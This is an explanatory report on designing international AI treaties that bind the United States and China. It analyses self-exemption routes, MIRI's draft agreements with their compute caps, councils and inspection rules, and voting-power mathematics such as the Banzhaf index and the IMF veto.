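# Treaty designs for binding the leading AI powers to their own rules

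## How leading powers escape security treaties, and five designs meant to stop them

A security treaty is an agreement between states to limit weapons or other dangerous technology. Each state accepts the limits because its rivals do too. The classic examples cover nuclear and chemical weapons. In the 2020s, researchers and campaigners began drafting such treaties for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They feared that a very capable system could escape its developers' control, attack infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon, and that the damage would cross borders.

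A treaty to bind the leading AI powers has to restrain two states above all, the United States and China. Most frontier developers, meaning the companies and state laboratories that train the most capable models, work in one of the two, and US companies design the most advanced AI chips. The same strength makes both states hard to hold to a rule. The history of security treaties includes many cases of self-exemption, in which a powerful state escapes a rule that it applies to others.

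### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents to it, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for consent. States usually consent in two steps. A government first signs the text. Under Article 18 of the Convention, it must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it either joins or makes clear that it will not. The second step is ratification, which formally makes the state a party. A US president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties.

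Most treaties with many members take effect only after a certain number or kind of states have joined, a requirement called a participation threshold. Once the treaty is in force, every party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Articles 26 and 27).

A state can avoid a treaty's obligations by never joining, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". The main exception is custom. If states follow a treaty's rule widely enough, and do so because they think the law requires it, the rule can come to bind non-parties too. But custom usually forms slowly, and on the usual view a state that objects from the beginning and keeps objecting is not bound. The United States signed the Vienna Convention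 in 1970 but never ratified it, although its government treats much of the text as customary law. China joined in 1997.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a non-party without its consent, but the parties may agree to withhold things the non-party wants. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bars parties from trading in those chemicals with states outside the agreement.

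Many security treaties also have an organisation that oversees compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have roughly the same structure: a conference of all members, a smaller council that meets more often, and a technical staff with inspectors. Such a body can make a noncompliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. It has no police to enforce the finding, but it can suspend some of the state's membership rights and, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

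States can also escape a treaty by withdrawing from it. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same clause, with 90 days' notice. Under both treaties, the departing state decides for itself whether this condition is met.

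### Three routes of self-exemption

The simplest way to escape a treaty is to stay out of it, and a state can do this while appearing to join. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states, including these two, have all ratified it. Either country can therefore block it by doing nothing, and it is still not in force.

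A second way for a leading power to escape is to join the treaty on better terms than the other members. The UN Security Council is the clearest example. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so it can veto any measure to punish itself. Charter amendments also need ratification by all five, so any one of them can block the veto's abolition. The veto also affects other treaties, because when an inspection body refers a noncompliance case to the Council, any permanent member can block action on it.

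The NPT grants a different kind of privilege by dividing its members into two classes. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, the same five that hold the veto. Every other party must renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. The five must not help others get nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but meanwhile they keep their arsenals and accept inspection only by voluntary agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967, and the privilege was part of what it took to get them to join. Here too, an amendment needs the approval of all five.

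The last route is to leave a treaty, or to stay and disobey it. In 2002 the United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia after giving the required six months' notice. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, as the UN Charter allows, and the United States vetoed the resolution that called for compliance. It had combined two routes, using its privilege in the Council to defy the Court safely. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the award void, but it remains a party to the convention.

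### Five designs

Voting without vetoes is meant to stop leading powers from holding special privileges inside the treaty. The treaty body decides by a majority, perhaps a large one, and no state can block a decision alone. Under weighted voting, in which members hold unequal numbers of votes, a state with a large enough share can still block a decision, so removing formal vetoes is not enough.

Symmetric inspection means inspectors visit every frontier developer under the same rules, whether in California, Hangzhou or a country with one small laboratory. It removes the kind of privilege the NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states. It also makes secret defiance harder, provided inspectors can get into the places that matter.

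Controls built into chips are meant to stop states from leaving a treaty or defying it. Large-scale AI training needs thousands of specialised chips, and a hardware mechanism in the chip or its enclosure could report on the chip's use, limit it or stop it. A government can quickly expel inspectors, but chips already installed in its data centres would keep their limits unless its engineers found a way to remove them. The mechanism could also apply to a state that never joined the treaty, if that state had to buy its chips from the parties.

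Joint international development addresses the temptation to stay out. Several states own one organisation, the joint project, which develops advanced AI for all of them, and a state must join to share in the results. In the stricter versions, members also give up their national projects, so a state that leaves has to start again from behind.

Automatic triggers are meant to stop a powerful state from using its influence to prevent a penalty. The treaty names an event, such as a refused inspection, and a consequence that follows without a new political decision. In a softer form, the consequence follows unless enough members vote to stop it. Such a rule prevents a state from using its privileges to block enforcement, and gives it more to lose by openly defying the treaty.

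### What a design has to do

The two tests that matter for each design are whether it binds a leading power that has joined and whether it still works if that power refuses to join.

A design passes the first test only if someone can detect a breach by the United States or China, someone can decide that it is a breach, and a consequence then follows that the offender would mind and could not prevent. A written duty is not enough. The United States had a duty to comply with the 1986 judgment, but no one could impose a consequence without American consent.

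The second test is whether a treaty can reduce danger without a power that refuses to join, since Article 34 leaves that power under no obligation. It can if the remaining parties usefully limit one another or control something the outsider needs. Otherwise the treaty may do little, or even harm its members, because a state that restrains its own developers while a rival continues falls behind without becoming safer. This risk is a reason to require high participation before a treaty takes effect, although such a requirement has kept the test-ban treaty from entering into force.

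Treaties often bring leading powers in by exempting them, which is roughly the bargain of the NPT, because strict terms give those powers a reason to stay out. The main question about the five designs is whether any of them can get leading powers to join and still bind them.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Neither leading power had accepted a treaty limit on the AI systems its developers may train. Companies in the United States had made a set of promises, and the two governments were talking to each other.

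The promises date from 29 September 2026, when the White House gathered the leaders of several large technology companies and they signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) The law firm Baker Botts describes its contents in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly, to set safety standards and to put four layers of control in place:

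- controls during training and deployment that track a model's behaviour in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems;
- internal teams that check whether this monitoring works and fix what they find;
- outside auditors who assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

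The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and described it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. It has no standing in treaty law, because companies signed it and no second state is involved. Its outside audits resemble inspections, but the board of the audited company has the final say on the audit report. China does not take part in the Accord.

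The two governments also began talking in September. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue was part of the countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that China's foreign ministry used much the same words but kept the term "AI", whereas the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "SI". Neither account, as reported, includes limits on what developers may train, inspections or penalties.

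When Berkowitz (2026) reported the deal in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear what counted as an incident or what each side had to tell the other through the channel. Until the two governments settle that, each decides for itself whether it has anything to report, which gives both a small self-exemption. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

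American officials have also said they want to limit the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the article The Straits Times carried, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, the second test is more urgent than the first.

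The next exchange was due by the end of November. Before that, the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said there that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China for the US side, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither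 government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A spoken agreement can in principle bind states, but this one has no public text that could be used to judge a breach.

Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he gave no details or date. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the US public broadcaster NPR, calls this a new move for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China win. In Shenzhen that same week he had declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported, and his administration had issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. All of this is compatible with a joint limit between two governments, but not with a treaty body that could outvote them.

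On 24 November Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the US–China AI dialogue as due that month, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. Public reports in early December did not make clear whether the session took place or produced anything. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year. It also mentioned a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders on UN reform and the jurisdiction of international courts. As holders of the veto, all three countries have a good deal to protect on both subjects.

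## What the draft AI treaties say

Governments have negotiated one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit AI training. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would, but no government has adopted any of them. These drafts are still useful because drafting a treaty requires specifying who makes decisions, who approves inspections and who can block them, details that a speech can leave vague.

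### Proposals that left the decisions for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) was one of the first draft AI treaties. Its central rule is a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The parties would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. Since that agency would not exist when states joined, the draft could not settle who would rule on a breach by the United States or China. Either country could formally accept the cap and then reject every version of the agency that might inspect it.

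In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims, then negotiate the more demanding limits in protocols that they ratify separately. A leading power can therefore join the convention without accepting those limits. For example, the United States joined the 1992 UN climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. The climate convention's members have also never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, and a few determined countries can hold them up.

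Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian campaigner who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, would settle the voting rules first. He proposes an assembly of states with votes weighted by population and GDP. If the two measures counted equally and every country attended, the United States would have about 15 per cent of the votes and China about 17 per cent, on rough figures for 2025. Even together, they would fall just short of being able to block a two-thirds decision, but either could avoid being outvoted by staying out of the assembly.

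### One limit, written twice

The fullest texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and their drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In September 2025, MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany a book on the subject. Two months later, four members of its technical governance team produced a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept the numerical limits but changed who would be in charge.

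Both drafts prohibit training runs that use more than a total of 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers may carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and they need not tell anyone about runs below 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. Without this limit, developers could keep improving the large models that already exist.

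Scher and colleagues illustrate the scale with a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

The upper limit is low by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The same upper limit applies to every party, so the leading powers would give up the most because their developers train the largest models.

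A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less restrictive over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Both drafts therefore restrict research into more efficient training and let officials change the thresholds quickly.

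The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's council approves it. The two drafts differ on this point because their councils are very different.

### A council of fifteen and a council of two

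| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | Fifteen: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority | Consensus |
| Supervised training runs | The agency reviews them; 30 days' silence counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
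| Challenge inspections | Majority | Consensus |
| Amendments to the main text | Every party must accept | Council members decide by consensus |

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three-part structure as the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation. Its conference elects ten members of the council for two-year terms. The permanent members of the UN Security Council also have guaranteed seats, but each has one vote, like every other member, and no veto.

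The five permanent members have some power, but they cannot stop an inspection that the ten elected members support, because eight votes are enough to approve one when all fifteen members vote. Appointing a Director-General takes ten votes, so the five could block a candidate with one ally. The quorum is also ten, so the five could prevent a meeting by boycotting it only if at least one elected member joined them.

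In its notes to Article III, on governance, MIRI explains that the five permanent seats follow the example of the NPT, which it says would probably have failed early without the five nuclear-weapon states as central partners. MIRI also concedes that governments may be unwilling to give an international organisation so much authority, or may suspect that its most powerful members would control it. As an alternative, it suggests that the United States and China could begin with a narrow agreement between themselves and bring in other states later. MIRI intended the 15-seat council for a world in which many governments had already recognised the danger.

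By November the draft had adopted the alternative. The United States and China are the council's only initial members. If they disagree on a proposal, nothing changes, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues explain in the notes that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that this arrangement gives each enough assurance about the other while taking away as little autonomy as possible. They add that the agreement can adapt fastest if few parties have to approve a change.

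Other countries could join, but as members of a lower class. The council may invite some of them to its discussions, and they may suggest amendments, which the council is free to ignore. An amendment takes effect once the council's members agree on it. A country such as India or France would therefore accept in advance whatever the United States and China later decided together, unless it gained a seat or left. In return, the council's members pay the regular budget. The NPT similarly separates nuclear-weapon states from everyone else, but here the ceiling on training applies to both classes.

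Later publications have not reversed the change. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the consensus rule, the vetoes and the double approval of training runs. It describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" a body of two, which makes expansion sound less likely than in the original. Scher and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. MIRI's *Article III*, on the book's website, has the same 15-seat council and majority votes as the full September text, so MIRI has two treaties online that conflict on who decides.

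### Permission to train

Under the September draft, a government must report a planned training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. It must also hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. If the agency does not answer within thirty days, the developer may begin. The agency can extend its review as often as it likes, but the government can appeal to the Director-General or the council. The agency keeps the details of a lawful run confidential.

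The November draft no longer treats silence as consent. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and either inspector may refuse or demand changes. The technical body passes its information about the run to both governments. The approval requirement covers every party, so a university in Brazil or a company in California would need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a run of 10^23 FLOP.

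Under this clause, the veto restrains the leading powers because a training run cannot go ahead unless the members agree. China and the United States can therefore each block a run by a developer in the other country. Under the September draft, neither government could do that alone.

The protection weakens once a run has begun. The technical body may order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, but any council member can veto the body's decisions. As written, the text would let the United States overrule a pause at an American company, even though a Chinese inspector could have stopped the run from starting. The September draft gives no single member this veto.

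### Who can send inspectors

Both drafts require continuous monitoring of declared chip clusters. They rely on challenge inspections for undeclared sites, which are short-notice visits to a place where a party suspects a breach. Any party may request one, and if the council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. A country doesn't have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

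The September draft lets a majority of the council order an inspection, whereas the November draft requires consensus, so a member suspected of a violation can block the inspection. The United States can refuse an inspection in Nevada and China can refuse one in Guizhou, but Brazil and Germany could not refuse one that the two powers wanted.

Both MIRI texts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections, but they leave out one of its strongest features, the reverse vote. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even the September draft is weaker, because it requires a majority to vote in favour of an inspection.

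Both drafts also require the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the inspectors. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of acceptable people ready, which should prevent most disputes, but neither draft sets a deadline for approving a team or specifies what happens if a government rejects every name. A state that lost the vote in the September council could still try to delay the visit by withholding its approval.

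The November draft allows military and intelligence sites and other sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties might see this as unfair, but argue that it would make the agreement easier to accept. The clause would most benefit governments with large military data centres, which include the governments that most need monitoring under the treaty.

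The November draft relies heavily on intelligence gathering to make up for its weak inspection rule. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme, and the technical body would have to give them all its information unfiltered. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide activity from them. Their officials could interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures could reveal a secret project, but they would not give anyone the right to enter the building where it was being carried out.

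### A suspected training run in Nevada

Suppose Chinese intelligence notices a warehouse in Nevada that draws far more power than its owner can explain. China suspects it holds 10,000 undeclared H100s and that someone is using them to train a model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find such a cluster. Under the assumptions they use for 16 chips, the cluster would pass the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. A training run 100 times that limit would take about four months.

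Under either draft, China can start by raising its concern with the United States. The American government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. In this example, it answers that the warehouse holds ordinary web servers, but China does not believe it and asks for an inspection.

In the September version, the request goes to fifteen states, including the United States, which has one vote. If all fifteen take part, the United States needs seven other members to oppose the request or abstain in order to block it. Otherwise, the 24-hour clock starts, and China can have the warehouse watched while the two governments agree on a team. Inspectors might enter about a week after the first complaint, which is too late to keep the run under 10^24 FLOP but early enough to stop one meant to last for months.

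If the inspectors find the chips, a majority can declare the United States noncompliant, and the United States cannot block the finding. The majority can also require closer monitoring, order the United States to give up the hardware or call for sanctions. An American government prepared to break the treaty openly could still deny access to the site, but it would be defying a formal decision, and the same majority could treat the refusal as a further breach.

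In the November version, the request goes to the United States and China. China votes for an inspection and the United States votes against, so there is no consensus, the 24-hour clock never starts, and no inspection takes place. If China then asks the council to find a violation based on its own intelligence, the United States can block that too, because the draft does not bar an accused member from voting. The September draft doesn't either, but there the accused has only one of fifteen votes.

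China would still have some lawful options. It could look for a whistleblower, apply economic pressure, or invoke the article on enforcement, which permits sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort. The council would review such action only afterwards, and China could block any finding that it had gone too far. Inspections are meant to keep a country from having to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and acting on evidence it had no chance to check, but the American veto would leave China with that choice.

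If the company had instead declared its cluster, a Chinese inspector would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse. The November draft is stricter than the September draft with a developer that reports its work, but much weaker against a government that hides it.

### The case for a two-power veto, and the case against

The main argument for the veto is that the states the treaty is meant to bind may never join without one. The Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI supports this, since a council in which thirteen other states could help China send inspectors to Nevada is close to what the administration opposes. China has less reason to fear a council without a veto if it expects more support from other states, but it too would give up control over access to its most sensitive sites.

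Abecassis, who wrote the November draft with three others, compares it to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face a common threat. On this view, neither power needs a majority to discipline the other. Each stays in because it fears superintelligence, and each can retaliate. If the United States refused an inspection, China could stop approving American training runs the same day. That would be a real deterrent, but a limited one, because it would affect only runs below 10^24 FLOP. A government that had decided to train a much larger model in secret might accept that loss.

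The argument is also weaker than it seems. A veto removes one objection to joining, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If it did appear, it would be because the two governments had come to see uncontrolled AI as a threat to their survival. They might then accept stricter inspections than they would today, though no one can yet tell how much they would concede.

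The drafters expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could bring down the whole agreement. Their notes call challenge inspections a "critical function" because parties that cannot detect cheating may decide to cheat first. But the consensus rule makes these inspections unavailable in the case that worries the drafters most, because a government that is hiding chips could veto them and cite its military secrets. An honest government could invite inspectors in to clear its name, but one with real secrets might also refuse, so a refusal would not be good evidence of guilt.

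Neither draft works well if a leading power stays out. The November version cannot run as written without both leading powers, because the council would have one member and no one could obtain the second signature for a supervised training run. The September agency could still function even if all five permanent members stayed out, because the ten elected members would make up a quorum. They could inspect one another, and the draft would bar them from supplying AI chips to outsiders, but the agency would have no authority over the developers that caused the concern. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The fifteen articles of their agreement set no participation threshold, so the text does not protect a state from restraining itself too early.

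The United States and China could keep a council of their own without a veto over inspections. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the host could not veto a visit. Those inspections covered only agreed categories of declared sites, so they are not a precedent for inspecting a suspected undeclared site. Still, the November draft already limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. If either council member could order these alone, the United States and China would keep their control over the budget, the Director-General and the thresholds, but neither could block the other's inspections.

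## How voting rules create or remove a veto

Whether a state has a veto depends on how many votes each member has and how many a decision needs, so a state can have a veto even if the treaty text doesn't mention one. In MIRI's 15-seat council, each state has one vote, and no single state can block a decision that needs eight. If decisions needed all 15 votes, every state would have a veto.

Unanimity requires every member to agree. Diplomats more often work by consensus, where nobody objects, and the effect is much the same. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is some larger share, such as two-thirds. Either can be combined with weighted voting. A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts, for example most of the member states and states with most of the population. The quota is the share of votes a decision needs.

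### The veto condition

A member has a veto whenever all the other members' votes fall short of the quota. If W is the total number of votes, w the member's own votes and q the quota, the condition is W − w < q, or equivalently w > W − q. With 100 votes and a quota of 70, any member with more than 30 votes has a veto.

In a hypothetical council, states A to F have 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 votes. At a quota of 51, no state has a veto, because even without A the others have 60 votes. At a quota of 70, A has a veto because those 60 votes fall short, but B does not, because the other states have 80. At a quota of 85, B also has a veto, but C does not, because the other states have exactly 85.

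Members without a veto can still influence outcomes, and the Banzhaf index is a common measure of how much. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticize the voting rules of local governments. For each member, one counts the possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote decides whether the proposal passes. The member's index is this count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

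The other five states can combine in 32 ways. With a quota of 51, A's vote is decisive if the states already in favour have between 11 and 50 votes. In four combinations they have too few to reach the quota even with A (nobody, D alone, E alone or F alone), and in two they have enough without A (all five, or all except F). A is therefore decisive in the remaining 26. The same count gives 6 each for B and C, 4 each for D and E, and 2 for F, for a total of 48. A's index is 26/48, or 54 per cent.

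| | Votes | Index at quota 51 | Index at quota 70 | Index at quota 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54% | 41%, veto | 27%, veto |
| B | 20 | 12.5% | 23% | 27%, veto |
| C | 15 | 12.5% | 14% | 19% |
| D | 10 | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| E | 10 | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| F | 5 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Combinations that can pass a proposal, out of 64 | | 30 | 18 | 7 |

With a quota of 51, B's five extra votes give it no more power than C. B becomes as powerful as A when the quota is 85, despite having half as many votes. A's power index falls as the quota rises, even though A gains a veto, because the index also measures the power to get proposals passed, and almost nothing passes at 85.

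A treaty meant to bind A should be judged by how easily the other members can act against A. At a threshold of 51, they can do so only if B, C, D and E all agree, so A needs just one ally among them to block a decision. The index does not account for the alliances real states have, because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely.

### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly in proportion to their financial contributions. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but some need 70 per cent and the most important need 85 per cent.

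The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions require 85 per cent, so the United States can veto them, because all other countries together have only about 83.5 per cent. No other country has the 15 per cent or so that a veto requires. If a decision requires only 70 per cent, the United States cannot block it alone.

Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need a double majority. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the voting power, must accept an amendment. The three-fifths requirement lets a large group of small states block an amendment too, but it does not weaken the American veto.

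The United States has protected its veto more carefully than its share of the votes. In 1978, with the American share falling towards 20 per cent, members of the International Monetary Fund raised the largest majority required for any decision from 80 to 85 per cent, so the United States kept its veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that the United States has let its share fall over time to make room for new members, while spending less and protecting its veto. China, long unhappy with its own share, led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4 per cent of the votes. That bank's most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China has a veto over them.

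A veto also works through delay. In December 2023, governors with 92.86 per cent of the voting power approved a 50 per cent increase in contributions (IMF, 2023). The American governor must have been among them, because the others did not have enough votes to reach that figure. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of the contributions consent in writing. The United States provides more than 15 per cent, so the increase needs its consent. In April 2026 the IMF's head was still hoping that the US Congress would approve it that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 15 November 2026.

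### Votes weighted by computing power

An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power, much as the IMF weights them by financial contributions. The argument for this is that the states with the most AI chips have the most to give up and would want votes in proportion.

The latest national shares come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent is in other countries.

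With those weights, the United States could decide alone under a simple majority, a two-thirds rule or any other quota up to 72 per cent. Its Banzhaf index would be 100 per cent, meaning that no other state's vote could change the outcome. Above 72 per cent it would need partners but would keep its veto, since the rest of the world has only 28 per cent. China would get a veto only if the quota were above 90 per cent. At 85 per cent, for example, the United States and the smaller states could impose a limit on China, but no combination of other states could impose one on the United States.

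Better data would do little to change this result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario, assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent. That leaves 69 per cent for the United States, still enough to win a two-thirds vote on its own. Counting chips by owner instead of location gives a similar result, because Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

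China's voting weight is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. China would have to declare those chips to get votes for them. This is an advantage of the scheme, because a treaty that limits chips otherwise gives every state a reason to hide them. But a state could also gain votes by building more data centres, which conflicts with the treaty's aim of restraining AI development.

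The scheme also works badly if a leading power refuses to join. If the United States stayed out, China would have 10 of the remaining 28 points, or 36 per cent. The other members would have 64 per cent, too little for a two-thirds majority, so China would have a veto that exempted it from the rules.

### The ozone treaty's double majority

The Montreal Protocol originally let the heaviest users of the chemicals it covers jointly block stricter limits, however many states wanted them. Parties can tighten these limits through a step called an adjustment. Under the 1987 text, published by the UN Environment Programme, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals.

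In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test. The amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), divides the parties into two groups. One contains developing countries that used little of the chemicals and get more time to comply. The other contains all other parties, mainly industrial countries. Under the current rule, in UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of all parties present and voting, and a majority of each group.

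An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the 1992 adjustments were binding on all parties. A party that dislikes an adjustment cannot avoid it by declining to ratify it, as it could with an amendment. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but they negotiate knowing that a vote is possible.

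The obvious way to adapt the ozone treaty's voting rule to AI is to put the leading powers in one group and all other parties in another. Lowering the ceiling on training would then need the votes of two-thirds of all parties and a majority of each group. But the leading group would have only two members, the United States and China. A majority of two is two, so each would have a veto. The ozone treaty avoids this because both of its groups have many members.

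One way to remove the veto is to enlarge the leading group, for example to include every state with at least 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. With five members, three would make a majority, so neither leading power could block a decision alone. China would probably object that most of the extra members were American allies.

The other repair is to require support from only half of the leading group. Suppose the treaty has 30 parties, and China and 22 of the 28 smaller states vote to lower the ceiling while the United States votes against. The proposal has 23 votes, three more than two-thirds, and a clear majority of the smaller states. It fails under the strict double majority because only one of the two leading powers supports it, but it passes under the half rule and binds the United States. The two leading powers could still block a proposal together, but neither could block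 one that the other and enough smaller states supported. Both powers would have to join for this version to work, because if one stayed out, the other would be the whole leading group and would regain its veto.

### Why powerful states want a veto

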